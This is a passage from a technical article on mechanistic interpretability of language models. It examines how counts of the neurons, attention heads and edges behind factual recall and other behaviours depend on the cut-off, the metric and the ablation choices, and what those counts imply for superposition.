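Ten heads also contain more than 300 neurons. Each head has 128 attention neurons, so ten have 1,280. Removing the ten heads left about half of the answer's probability, while removing the 300 neurons left almost none.

### Heads that each push part of the way

Zeroing heads shows that they matter, but not what each one contributes. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) examines each head's contribution in Pythia 2.8B, the same model in which the Google DeepMind team looked for lookup neurons. The researchers wrote 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", and used only prompts for which the correct token was among the model's top ten predictions.

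Such a prompt contains two clues. The subject, "The Colosseum", suggests Italy but also Rome. The relation, "is in the country of", suggests Italy but also Spain and every other country. To find out which clue a head uses, Chughtai and colleagues split its direct effect on the answer by the position that the information came from. This is possible because a head's output is a weighted sum over positions:

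direct effect = Σ over positions of (attention weight) × (u · Mx)

Here x is the rescaled vector at a position, M is the head's fixed matrix and u is the vocabulary vector for "Italy". Suppose a head's attention weight is 0.6 on the subject, "Colosseum", and 0.2 on the relation, "country", and u · Mx is 2.0 at "Colosseum" and 0.5 at "country". The subject then contributes 0.6 × 2.0 = 1.2 to the logit and the relation contributes 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, a ratio of 12 to 1.

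Chughtai and colleagues averaged these contributions over all prompts with the same relation. They called a head a subject head if the subject tokens contributed more than ten times as much as the relation tokens, a relation head if the reverse was true, and a mixed head otherwise. They acknowledged that these boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

| Component | What it promotes | Share of the top ten heads (%) | Share of the correct token's logit (%) |
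|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Facts about the subject | 37 | 18 |
| Relation heads | Many possible answers to the question | 33 | 24 |
| Mixed heads | Both | 30 | 27 |
| MLP layers at the last token | Many possible answers to the question | – | 30 |

The top ten are the heads with the largest direct effects on each prompt, so ten is a cut-off the researchers chose, not a count of all the heads involved. The mix of head types depends on the question. For "plays the sport of", the top ten were two subject heads, one relation head and seven mixed heads, while for "is in the country of" they were four subject heads, two relation heads and four mixed heads. The logit shares leave out several components that lowered the correct token's logit.

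Subject heads contribute their facts whether or not those facts are relevant to the question. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still promotes "basketball". L16H20, which the Google DeepMind team used to read an athlete's sport, is a subject head for sport. Relation heads promote much the same answers for every subject. When Chughtai and colleagues swapped the outputs of the five most important relation heads between prompts about different athletes, average performance did not fall.

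An invented example with one head of each kind shows how the right answer can win even if neither head ranks it first:

| | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added by the subject head | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Added by the relation head | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Total | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

The subject head alone would make the model answer "Rome", and the relation head alone would make it answer "Spain". With both heads, the model answers "Italy" because it is the only answer that both promote strongly. If these were the only three tokens, the probability of "Italy" would be 58 per cent. Adding a second, identical pair of heads would double all the totals and raise that probability to 78 per cent. Extra heads can therefore make a model more confident without doing anything new.

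The model's outputs fit this account. After "Fact: The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", its top three tokens were France, Belgium and Paris. Belgium is the wrong country, and Paris is the tower's city, which doesn't answer the question.

The example also shows why the number of important heads depends on which wrong answer a researcher compares with the right one. If the score is the logit of Italy minus that of Spain, the subject head contributes 1.5 and the relation head −0.2, so only the subject head seems to help. If the score is Italy minus Rome, the subject head contributes −0.5 and the relation head 1.3. Chughtai and colleagues make a similar criticism of *Interpretability in the Wild*, which scored the difference between two names and so left out whatever makes the model produce a name at all.

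The division between subject and relation is less clear in Pythia 6.9B, a larger model. One head promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the relation. Other heads had already copied information about the athlete to the word "sport", and when that copying was blocked, the first head no longer favoured the right sport.

### One operation spread over several heads

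In the additive account, several heads contribute to an answer, but each has a function that can be described separately. Attention head superposition, the superposition hypothesis applied to heads, is the stronger claim that one operation may be spread over several heads, each of which also takes part in other operations. A model could then perform more operations than it has heads.

Chughtai and colleagues illustrate this with two heads and three tasks, A, B and C, each of which has its own correct output. When head X is active, it adds 1 to the output for A, 2 to that for B and −2 to that for C. Head Y adds 1, −2 and 2. The model handles all three tasks by activating different combinations:

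| Task | Active heads | Output for A | Output for B | Output for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X and Y | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | X | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| C | Y | 1 | −2 | 2 |

The correct output is always the highest, although tasks B and C cause some interference on A. Task A exists only as a combination of heads, so a researcher who studied X alone would conclude that X mainly performs task B.

The researchers originally chose factual recall because they hoped to find that the relation in a prompt selects a combination of heads to retrieve the right kind of fact. A model probably knows more kinds of facts than it has heads, so it might use combinations of heads to tell them apart. They found only a handful of heads whose attention to the subject depended interpretably on the relation, and all of these dealt with countries. Most subject heads contributed the same facts whatever the relation was. This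 is evidence against one form of superposition in factual recall, though it comes mostly from one model and a small set of prompts.

Not all of the heads they studied were specialists. On 10,000 prompts from a larger collection of facts, the strongest outputs of one subject head for sport included words about beer, guns and the stock market as well as tennis and wrestling. A head that seemed to specialise in transport and consumables was among the more important mixed heads for sports and countries. The researchers suggest this is because some words, such as "Golf", belong to both sport and transport.

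More direct evidence comes from He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. They trained replacements for the attention layers of a small model, Pythia 160M, roughly as transcoders replace MLP layers. Each replacement approximates the original layer's output with many simpler heads. A head in Pythia 160M can write to the residual stream in 64 dimensions, but a replacement head can write along only one direction, so its output is a single number times a fixed vector. Each original layer has 12 heads, and its replacement has about 6,000, of which 64 are active at any token.

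He and colleagues then traced each replacement head's output back to the original heads. They counted the smallest number of original heads that together supplied more than 90 per cent of it:

| Original heads needed | Share of replacement heads |
|---|---|
| One | About a half |
| Two | About a quarter |
| Three | About an eighth |
| More than three | About an eighth |

About half of the replacement heads therefore combine the work of more than one original head. The paper's main text gives this share as about 25 per cent, which matches the share that needs three or more original heads. For example, heads 0 and 7 in layer 5 contribute almost equally to a replacement head that predicts "you" when the preceding word was followed by "you" earlier in the text.

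These proportions depend on the researchers' choices as well as on the model. A replacement head that gets 89 per cent of its output from one original head counts as needing two. A larger or smaller dictionary might divide the work differently, as with a sparse autoencoder. Most of the replacement heads were inactive. Each group of 64 replacement heads has to compute attention weights in the same way, so the heads may not all be separate operations. The method examines one layer at a time and would miss an operation spread over several layers.

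Even these simpler heads sometimes carry only part of a piece of information. He and colleagues studied the prompt "36+62=" in Llama 3.1 8B and found three replacement heads that carry the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. This resembles the composition scheme in Olah's account, since each head has a clear meaning and also helps represent other numbers.

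### Duplicates and backups

Two heads that write in the same direction may be doing the same job twice, which would not be superposition. The replacement head for "you" could be an example, because both of the original heads behind it are induction heads, which continue a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. The measurement by He and colleagues gives the same result whether two heads are duplicates or parts of a single operation.

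The example with heads X and Y suggests that researchers could distinguish superposition from redundancy by removing part of the combination and checking whether the model gives a specific wrong answer. In the example, removing Y on task A would leave only X, which adds 1 to A and 2 to B, so the model would switch to output B. If X and Y were duplicates, removing one would weaken output A without promoting B, so the model would still give the right answer.

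*Interpretability in the Wild* describes a less obvious form of redundancy in GPT-2 small, where backup heads normally do little to copy the right name into the answer but take over when researchers ablate the heads that usually copy it. Chughtai and colleagues note that others have found similar self-repair, called the hydra effect, in factual recall.

Self-repair can make an important head look unimportant when it is ablated. Suppose one head adds 2.0 to the answer's logit and a backup adds 0.2. If zeroing the first head makes the backup's contribution rise to 1.5, the logit falls by only 0.7. Zeroing both heads would lower it by 2.2. A list of direct effects would show the first head's full contribution but only 0.2 from the backup, even though the backup makes up for most of the loss when the first head is zeroed. Self-repair may also have reduced the effect when Yu and Ananiadou zeroed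 ten heads. If so, those heads normally contribute more than the ablation suggests.

To avoid this problem, Chughtai and colleagues removed only each component's direct contribution to the logits. Later components still received its original output, so they had no change to compensate for. They did this for subject heads, relation heads, mixed heads and MLP layers in turn, on eight relations. The model's loss rose in every case, but by very different amounts. For "plays the sport of", it rose by 17 per cent without the subject heads' direct contributions and by 483 per cent without those of the MLP layers. All four mechanisms therefore help with the answer, but the experiment removed whole groups of components, so it doesn't show how few heads would be enough.

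### From 67 heads to 189

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, tested how many heads are enough for in-context learning, in which a model learns a rule from examples in the prompt. They gave models up to twelve sentences labelled with arbitrary words and asked for the label of a new sentence. For example, "foo" might follow pleasant events and "bar" unpleasant ones. The model has to retrieve the answer from earlier in the prompt, because it can't have memorised what the labels mean there. This differs from factual recall, such as answering a question about the Colosseum, which depends on knowledge from training.

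Their main model was Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 heads. After many smaller experiments, they had identified roles for 67 of them. They tested this list by leaving those 67 heads unchanged and replacing every other head's output at the last token with a reference value. They measured performance as a margin, the log probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. A positive margin means that the model gives the correct label a higher probability.

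| Heads kept at the last token | Source of the replacement values | Margin with symbol labels | Margin with rare-word labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | None needed | 0.55 | 1.13 |
| 67 named heads | Average over ordinary text | −0.88 | −0.79 |
| Random set of the same size | Average over ordinary text | −0.79 | −0.83 |
| None | Average over ordinary text | −0.81 | −0.82 |
| 79 named heads | Similar prompts | 0.27 | 0.67 |
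| Random set of about the same size | Similar prompts | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| 189 named heads | Similar prompts | 1.44 | 2.40 |

In the first test, the 67 heads did no better than random heads or no heads at all. This doesn't prove that the list was wrong, because the test replaced about a thousand outputs with averages over ordinary text. Those averages were far from what the heads normally produce on these prompts, and probably put the model in a state that its later layers couldn't use. When Gao and Gao took the replacement values from other prompts with the same pair of labels, and added 12 heads found in a further search, the named heads clearly beat random ones, but they preserved only about half of the margin with symbols and three-fifths with rare words.

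The researchers reached the set of 189 by adding 110 heads they had identified while studying labels with meanings of their own, such as "animal" and "food". The set includes about 16 per cent of the model's heads. It more than doubles the normal margin, so it gets the right answer but doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour accurately. The final sets in the other two models had 122 and 163 heads. All these counts cover only the last step of the task, because every head ran normally at earlier tokens.

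The margin can exceed its normal value because some of the discarded heads work against the correct answer. Gao and Gao identified 24 heads they call "brakes", which lower the logit of the most recent label in the prompt. Removing these heads raised the margin by 1.39, compared with 0.22 for 24 random heads, but left the model biased towards that label. Keeping only heads that promote the right answer removes heads that normally keep the model from being overconfident or biased.

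Opposing contributions are large in factual recall too. In Yu and Ananiadou's data, the positive scores of Llama-7B's attention neurons add up to 30.5 when the model answers with the name of a language. The net total is only 6.7, so the negative scores must add up to about −24.

Gao and Gao also give some evidence that heads cooperate rather than merely duplicate one another. Their "readers" are heads that find earlier sentences of the same class as the new one and copy their labels. Removing any single reader lowered the margin by at most 0.09. Removing twenty together lowered it by 0.74, while removing twenty random heads made almost no difference. Removing one reader has little effect partly because no head directly adds more than 0.2 to the margin. A margin of 1.3 therefore requires at least seven heads.

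The 20 readers do not seem to be duplicates, since 17 of them seem to supply something that the other three lack. Gao and Gao removed those 17, which lowered the margin by 0.89 with rare-word labels. Multiplying the outputs of the remaining three by four still left the margin 0.46 below normal, and multiplying them by eight made it worse.

This evidence for cooperation is fairly weak, because amplifying a head's output can disrupt the model in other ways. Multiplying the outputs of the same three heads by eight lowered the margin even when all the other readers were working. Cooperation on one task also doesn't establish superposition, which would further require the same heads to take part in other operations.

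## How the count changes with the threshold

Chughtai and colleagues looked at the ten attention heads with the largest direct effects on an answer, while Gao and Gao ended up with 189 heads. Attribution scores tend to fall gradually down a ranking, so a researcher has to choose a cutoff, and neither number marks a natural boundary between heads that matter and heads that don't. The choice of cutoff can change a count by a factor of ten or more, and it can change which of two models appears to have the smaller circuit.

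### Four kinds of cut-off

| Cut-off | Example | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of top components | The ten highest-scoring MLP neurons | How much that many components can do |
| A minimum score | Every neuron with at least 0.5 per cent of the output (the Texas circuit) or 20 per cent of the top score (Dai and colleagues) | How many components are individually strong |
| A cumulative share | Enough components to cover 90 per cent of all the scores | How concentrated the scores are |
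| A faithfulness target | Enough components to keep 85 per cent of the behaviour when everything else is ablated | How many components are enough |

When researchers fix the number of components they select, they measure what those components do, not how many components matter. When Yu and Ananiadou removed ten MLP neurons from Llama-7B, the answer's probability fell by more than half. The same drop could occur in a model where another 10,000 neurons also mattered.

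A count based on a minimum score depends on what the scores are compared with. Suppose the top neuron scores 1.0 and ten others score 0.3. All eleven pass a cut-off of 20 per cent of the top score. If the top neuron scored 2.0 instead, only it would pass, although the other ten would contribute as much as before.

A cumulative-share cut-off includes weak components if together they make up a large part of the total score. Like the first two cut-offs, it can be calculated from the scores alone.

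Only a faithfulness target requires testing the ablated network. Even then, the count is an upper limit on how many components the behaviour needs, because the researcher adds them in a particular order and another order might reach the target with fewer.

### Strong components and long tails

An invented example shows how far these cut-offs can disagree. Suppose a model has 10,000 components, all with positive scores. In one version, the scores fall as 1/rank, so the second component scores half as much as the first and the hundredth scores a hundredth as much. In the other, each score is 0.9 times the one before. The top k components then hold these shares of the total:

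1/rank: (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10,000)

0.9 times the one before: 1 − 0.9ᵏ

| Cut-off | Components if scores fall as 1/rank | Components if each score is 0.9 times the one before |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20% of the top score | 5 | 16 |
| At least 0.5% of the total | 20 | 29 |
| 50% of the total | 75 | 7 |
| 80% of the total | about 1,400 | 16 |
| 90% of the total | about 3,800 | 22 |
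| 95% of the total | about 6,100 | 29 |

The 1/rank version has the smaller count with a minimum score but by far the larger count with a cumulative share, because it has fewer strong components and a long tail of weak ones that together hold most of the total. Its 5 components that pass the 20 per cent cut-off hold 23 per cent of the total, while the 16 that pass in the other version hold 81 per cent.

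Raising the target from 50 to 95 per cent multiplies the count by about 80 in the 1/rank version and by about 4 in the other, so the shape of the tail is more informative than any single count.

The tail also complicates comparisons between models of different sizes. Suppose the 1/rank version had 100,000 components instead of 10,000, with the top 10,000 scores unchanged. Reaching half of the total would then take 237 components instead of 75, while the number with at least 0.5 per cent of the total would fall from 20 to 16.

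### Scores that cancel

Real scores can also be negative, so a "share of the total" depends on which total the researcher uses.

For questions whose answer is a language, Yu and Ananiadou report that the scores of all MLP neurons in Llama-7B add up to 2.5. The positive scores add up to 77.4, so the negative ones must add up to about −75. The top 100 neurons have a combined score of 6.4, which is 256 per cent of the net total but only 8 per cent of the positive total.

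In the same data, the top 100 neurons average 0.064 each, so about 40 of them are enough to reach the net total. The next 100 average only 0.018, and no lower-ranked neuron can add more than that. Reaching half of the positive total would therefore take at least 1,800 neurons, and reaching 90 per cent at least 3,400. Depending on which total they used, someone could claim from these data that 40 neurons account for the whole answer or that thousands account for only part of it.

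The share of the net total also varies, mostly because the net total itself varies. In Llama-7B, the combined score of the top 100 MLP neurons ranges only from 5.5 to 7.0 across the six types of answer. The net total ranges from 2.5 to 6.5, so the share ranges from 102 to 256 per cent. In GPT-2-large, the net total for languages rounds to 0.0, which makes the share meaningless.

The 300 neurons have a combined score close to the net total for all neurons because the remaining neurons' large positive and negative scores nearly cancel. The close match therefore doesn't show that the remaining neurons do very little, which weakens it as a reason to stop at 300.

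The percentages are also approximate because the scores don't add. Each score is an increase in log probability, which grows more slowly as the answer becomes more likely. Suppose a model has only two tokens with equal logits, and each of two neurons adds 2 to the logit of the right one. Either neuron alone raises the probability from 50 to 88 per cent, a score of 0.57. Together they raise it to 98 per cent, a score of 0.67, although their separate scores sum to 1.13. In Llama-7B, the MLP total for languages is 2.5 when Yu and Ananiadou score each neuron separately but 1.74 when they score each layer as a whole.

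### A comparison that depends on the target

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, September 2026) shows that the choice of target can decide which of two models has the smaller circuit. It compares two versions of GPT-2 small that started from the same weights and trained on the same billion tokens. One had standard training and the other had adversarial training, in which an algorithm makes small changes to the token vectors to increase the model's loss, and the model learns to predict the text despite them.

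The task was indirect object identification, not factual recall. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, the model should give "Mary" a higher probability than "John". Both versions ranked the correct name higher more than 99 per cent of the time.

Elimadi counted edges instead of components. An edge is the connection through which one component's output reaches a later component. The model has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, with 32,491 edges. Elimadi ranked the edges by the absolute size of their attribution scores, kept the top k, and gave every other edge its value from a prompt with the two names swapped. The count is the first of 16 tested sizes to reach the target:

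| Faithfulness target | Edges, standard training | Edges, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The standard model has the smaller set at 70 per cent, but at 95 per cent it needs about half of its total edges, eight times as many as the other model needs.

The count depends heavily on the threshold because the standard model's faithfulness curve has a plateau. Faithfulness is 0.87 with 1,000 edges, only 0.91 with 8,000, and 0.98 with 16,000. A target of 0.87 would give a count of 1,000 edges, and a target of 0.92 would give 16,000.

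The adversarially trained model's faithfulness doesn't rise steadily either. It is 0.97 with 2,000 edges, 0.92 with 4,000 and 0.98 with 8,000. If the target were to reach 95 per cent and stay at least that high at every larger size tested, the count would be 8,000 instead of 2,000. Adding edges can lower faithfulness because a ranking by absolute size also includes edges that work against the right answer. With only the top edge, faithfulness is about −1 in both models, which is worse than with no edges.

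Faithfulness is zero when every edge takes its value from the swapped prompt, and the model should then prefer the wrong name. If that preference is as strong as its normal preference for the right name, 50 per cent faithfulness means no preference, and 85 per cent means a logit difference 70 per cent of normal. An 85 per cent target would be stricter if zero faithfulness meant no preference, because the logit difference would then have to reach 85 per cent of normal.

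Elimadi doesn't count sets below 85 per cent as circuits, and by that standard the adversarially trained model's circuit is never larger than the other model's. But the cutoff is a convention, which *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) also uses for models of protein sequences, citing earlier studies as the reason. If Elimadi had reported only the 85 per cent target, the two models' circuits would have appeared to be the same size.

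The advantage of adversarial training at the 90 and 95 per cent thresholds held in three other adversarially trained versions that passed the study's checks, and again when Elimadi repeated the comparison with different training text. All of this evidence comes from one small model and one task on which both versions perform equally well.

The target also affects comparisons between tasks. Elimadi also tested the models on choosing a year later than one in the prompt. For the standard model, reaching 90 per cent faithfulness took 256 edges on this task and 4,000 on the task with names, a sixteenfold difference. At 95 per cent, the counts were 8,000 and 16,000, a twofold difference.

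Elimadi trained sparse autoencoders on one layer of each model and counted the features needed to cover a given share of the total absolute attribution on the task with names. The standard model needed 48 features for 50 per cent, 193 for 80 per cent and 343 for 90 per cent, while the adversarially trained model needed 43, 163 and 276. The adversarially trained model needed fewer features at every cut-off, but its circuit was smaller only at the strictest faithfulness targets. Circuit size counts edges across the whole model, while the attribution measure counts features in one layer, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the unit from that of the cut-off.

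### Enough to produce the answer, enough to remove it

Faithfulness and completeness can also give different counts for the same prompt. *Sparse Transformer*, from October 2026, measures both in a small language model trained on children's stories. The model has five layers of 8,192 MLP neurons, and at each token only the eight most active neurons in each layer can contribute. The prompts are unfinished sentences, such as one about a cat that sees a mouse and starts to "chase", so they test story completion rather than factual recall.

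For each of 16 prompts, the researchers added neurons one at a time, up to a limit of 50, and set all other neurons to zero. In 15 cases, the set reached a faithfulness of 0.95, and the median number of neurons it needed was 12. They also recorded how many neurons they had to remove to bring the answer's probability down to a fifth of normal, a completeness of 0.2. The median for that test was 10.5, but the similar medians hide large differences between prompts:

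| Word the model predicts | Neurons for a faithfulness of 0.95 | Neurons for a completeness of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| mirror | 3 | more than 50 |
| voice | 5 | 6 |
| treasure | 12 | 37 |
| cry | 15 | 3 |
| table | 19 | 4 |
| paper | more than 50 | 18 |

Three neurons are enough for the model to predict "mirror", but removing them leaves 90 per cent of the word's probability, so the model must have other ways to produce it. For "table", removing four neurons almost eliminates the answer, but those four can't produce it without others. "Mirror" is an example of a circuit with a duplicate and "table" is an example of a bottleneck, the two situations in which a single test is misleading.

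The median of 12 is the size of a sufficient set, but such a set isn't always necessary. In 4 of the 15 cases that reached a faithfulness of 0.95, removing the set left more than half of the answer's probability. In 9 others, it left a fifth or less.

The researchers also report results for a fixed number of neurons. With 20 neurons, 14 of the 16 sets had a faithfulness of at least 0.95 and 11 had a completeness of 0.2 or lower. These figures cover every prompt, whereas the median of 12 leaves out the one that never reached the target.

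By design, at most 40 of this model's 40,960 neurons can be active at any one token, so these counts are not estimates for ordinary models. Twelve neurons are 0.03 per cent of the total, but equal to 30 per cent of that limit.

### What counts as damage

The count also depends on how the researcher measures behaviour. Accuracy is a "hard" metric, which changes only when the model's top answer changes from right to wrong or back. "Soft" metrics such as loss and KL divergence also register smaller changes. Loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer, while KL divergence compares the probabilities of all tokens before an ablation (p) with those afterwards (q):

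KL = Σ p × log(p/q)

Suppose a model must name an athlete's sport and the right answer is baseball. Removing any one of three components changes its output as follows:

| Component removed | Baseball | Football | Basketball | Top answer | Loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 10% | Right | 0.51 | 0 |
| A | 50% | 40% | 10% | Right | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| B | 60% | 10% | 30% | Right | 0.51 | 0.22 |
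| C | 44% | 46% | 10% | Wrong | 0.82 | 0.06 |

Only C changes accuracy, while A and C both change loss. KL divergence is nonzero for all three and highest for B, which does not change the probability of the correct answer.

When the Google DeepMind team cut connections between MLP layers in Pythia 2.8B, loss and KL divergence also changed much more than accuracy. The team considers these soft metrics more reliable when several components contribute to the same output, because removing one component rarely changes the top answer. For example, setting the baseball neuron to zero raises the loss considerably but usually leaves the answer correct.

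Soft metrics have the opposite weakness. Almost any ablation changes some probability slightly, so a count based on loss or KL divergence needs its own minimum effect size. KL divergence also includes changes unrelated to the fact.

An ablation can even look harmful on one soft metric and harmless on another. When Yu and Ananiadou removed the ten most active MLP neurons from Llama-7B, the average probability of the correct token rose slightly, but its average log probability fell from −2.24 to −2.35. This can happen when an ablation helps on some sentences and hurts on others. If the probability rises from 50 to 60 per cent on one sentence and falls from 10 to 5 per cent on another, the average rises from 30 to 32.5 per cent, but the average log probability falls from −1.50 to −1.75 because it gives more weight to the drop from 10 to 5 per cent.

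### What replaces the activation

The same threshold can give three different counts, depending on whether the researcher replaces activations with zero, their averages (mean ablation) or their values on another prompt (resample ablation).

Imagine three neurons that contribute to "Austin" in the Dallas question, each adding its activation directly to the answer's logit. The effect of an ablation is then the activation minus the value that replaces it. The other prompt asks about Oakland, and the average comes from ordinary text:

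| Neuron | Activation on the Dallas prompt | Average activation | Activation on the Oakland prompt | Effect of zero ablation | Effect of mean ablation | Effect of resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active on all text | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| "Capital" | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0 |
| "Texas" | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Counting neurons with an effect of at least 1.0 gives three under zero ablation, two under mean ablation and one under resample ablation. All three counts are reasonable, but they describe different things. Zero ablation finds everything that adds to the answer, mean ablation finds what is unusual about this prompt, and resample ablation finds what distinguishes Dallas from Oakland.

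The result of mean ablation also depends on which text the average comes from. If it came from questions about capitals instead of ordinary text, the "capital" neuron's average would be close to 2.0, and mean ablation would miss the neuron. This may be why the Google DeepMind team got similar results from mean ablation and resampling when they cut the connections between MLP layers. For resampling, they took replacement values from prompts about other athletes, which shared most of the task.

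In other cases the difference is large. Zero ablation of the baseball neuron raised the loss more than three times as much as mean ablation did, so a study with a cut-off between the two effects would count this neuron if it used zero ablation but not if it used mean ablation.

The best replacement value also depends on the model. In the model from *Sparse Transformer*, almost every neuron has an activation of zero at any given token, so zero is less risky there than in an ordinary model. With any replacement value, backup heads can hide the importance of the heads they stand in for.

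### Reporting a curve

Some counts also depend on a cut-off for how consistently a neuron is selected across samples. Pomerants and colleagues studied how a protein model fills in a missing amino acid when the surrounding segment appears twice in the protein. They began with a circuit of attention heads and whole MLP layers, then removed the lowest-scoring neurons from each layer. Keeping about 3 per cent of the neurons in each layer recovered most of the circuit's faithfulness. But the selected neurons varied with the random sample of proteins, so the researchers interpreted only those that appeared consistently. In the model ESM-3, this left 3,394 neurons, or 1.7 per cent of the total.

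In one selection, 3 per cent of the neurons were enough, while 1.7 per cent were selected reliably. Dai and colleagues similarly kept only neurons that most phrasings of a fact shared. Another choice is to keep the same percentage of neurons in every layer, since a single ranking for the whole model might keep many in some layers and almost none in others.

Anyone reporting a count should therefore state:

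- the model, the prompts and the behaviour measured, including any wrong answer used for comparison
- the unit, and whether one neuron at two positions counts once or twice
- which parts of the model were never candidates, such as attention heads in a count of MLP neurons
- the attribution method, the cut-off and the treatment of negative scores
- the metric and the replacement value used in the ablations
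- the results for both faithfulness and completeness, and whether they come from new prompts

The claim "twelve neurons carry the answer" is more useful when its conditions are stated. In a five-layer model built to use few neurons, a median of 12 MLP neurons was enough to keep 95 per cent of the probability of the next word in 15 of 16 story prompts. The researchers selected the neurons separately for each prompt and set all the others to zero. The count excludes attention heads.

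Even a full description like this gives only one point on a curve. A better report would plot faithfulness and completeness for circuits of every size, from one component to the whole model. Readers could then choose their own target and see whether a slightly stricter one would require a few more components or thousands more. They could also see whether two models' curves cross, as they do in Elimadi's study, where neither model has the smaller circuit at every target.

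## What a small or large count implies for superposition

One argument about superposition is that small counts show neurons are meaningful units. The opposing argument is that a model knows so much that facts must share neurons, even if only a few neurons serve each fact.

### The two arguments

The argument against extensive superposition is:

1. If a network stored most features in superposition, each feature would be a pattern over many neurons, and each of those neurons would also respond to unrelated features.
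2. No short list of neurons could then produce a behaviour, and removing a short list would not eliminate it.
3. Short lists pass both tests. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 of 458,752 MLP neurons are nearly sufficient and nearly necessary for subject-verb agreement, even on sentences that played no part in choosing them.
4. Neurons are therefore meaningful units, and superposition is weaker than many researchers believe.

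The argument for superposition is:

1. A language model can recall more facts than it has MLP neurons.
2. Each fact needs at least one neuron that helps to tell it apart from other facts.
3. Some neurons must therefore serve several facts, even if every fact needs only one.
4. Most facts have nothing to do with one another, so these neurons serve unrelated facts, which is superposition.

Nobody has counted the facts, but the first premise of this second argument is plausible. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats it as established that MLP layers store facts at the best rate information theory allows. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of about two bits per parameter. At that rate, an MLP neuron in Llama-7B, which has three vectors of 4,096 weights, could hold about 24,600 bits. Choosing one answer out of a million takes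 only about 20 bits, so a neuron used for a single fact would leave nearly all of its storage unused.

The first argument goes wrong at its first step, because a feature in superposition may involve only a few neurons. The weakest steps in the second argument are inferring claims about neurons from claims about facts, and inferring superposition from sharing.

### Few or many, exclusive or shared

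The arguments conflict because they concern two different properties, which can occur in any combination:

| | Each neuron serves one fact | Each neuron serves unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|
| **Few neurons per fact** | A local code: two neurons are active only for the capital of Texas | Sparse superposition: each fact has a small set of neurons, and the sets overlap |
| **Many neurons per fact** | Redundancy: hundreds of neurons are active only for the capital of Texas | Dense superposition: each fact is a pattern over most of a layer |

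A count for one prediction measures how many neurons contribute to that answer. Superposition concerns how many facts each neuron contributes to, which a researcher can find only by looking at what the same neurons do for other facts.

A small trained network shows that the top right cell is possible. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a network with only 50 neurons to output the ReLU of each of 100 input features. Each feature was zero 98 per cent of the time. Each feature activates five to seven neurons, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 features. A count of the carriers for one feature would be about six, although every neuron is in superposition.

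They also checked that these sets of neurons identify the features by moving the activations that one feature produced onto another feature's neurons. For every pair of features with sets of the same size, the network's highest output was then the second feature's.

The result depends on how errors were penalised in training. With the usual squared-error penalty, the network learned half of the features perfectly and ignored the rest. It learned all 100 only when the penalty used a higher power of the error, such as the fourth, which penalises a few large errors more heavily than many small ones. Language models train on a different objective and task, so this experiment shows that sparse superposition can arise in training, but not that it does in language models.

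According to Ivanitskiy and colleagues, superposition requires far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than total features. Superposition therefore predicts that only a few features will be active on a prompt.

A small number of neurons is still evidence against a dense code. If each feature were a random direction in a layer of 11,008 neurons, the 100 neurons with the largest entries would hold only about 8 per cent of the direction's squared length, and reaching 90 per cent would take about 4,900 neurons. The agreement result is hard to reconcile with a code this dense, so it is evidence against the bottom right cell, at least for that behaviour. It does not distinguish between the two cells in the top row.

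Models trained with few connections have smaller circuits, which suggests that ordinary training spreads computations more widely than necessary.

### How many facts would fit

The row and the column are not entirely independent, because the number of neurons per fact limits how many facts can have neurons of their own. Let N be the number of neurons, k the number that serve each fact and F the number of facts. Then:

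largest number of facts with exclusive neurons = N / k

average number of facts per neuron = F × k / N

The toy network fits the second formula: 100 features with an average of 5.5 neurons each, divided among 50 neurons, gives 11 features per neuron. Llama-7B has 352,256 MLP neurons. If it stores a million facts, which is an assumed figure, the results are:

| Neurons per fact | Facts that fit with exclusive neurons | Facts per neuron if the model stores a million |
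|---|---|---|
| 1 | 352,256 | 2.8 |
| 10 | about 35,000 | 28 |
| 100 | about 3,500 | 284 |
| 1,000 | about 350 | 2,839 |

If each fact used 100 neurons shared with no other fact, the model would have room for only about 3,500 facts. The capital, currency and main language of every country would take up about a sixth of that room. Using fewer neurons per fact reduces sharing, but can't eliminate it when there are a million facts.

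Counts from earlier studies are already too large for each fact to have its own neurons. Dai and colleagues selected an average of 4.13 neurons for each of 27,738 facts in BERT, which has 36,864 MLP neurons. The average neuron would therefore be used for about three facts, even though this is one of the smallest published counts. Yu and Ananiadou tested 3,141 sentences on Llama-7B. Giving each sentence 300 neurons of its own would require 942,300 neurons, but the model has only 483,328 MLP and attention neurons. The Llama-7B calculation is weaker evidence because the method selects 300 neurons even if a sentence needs fewer, and because different sentences may ask about the same fact.

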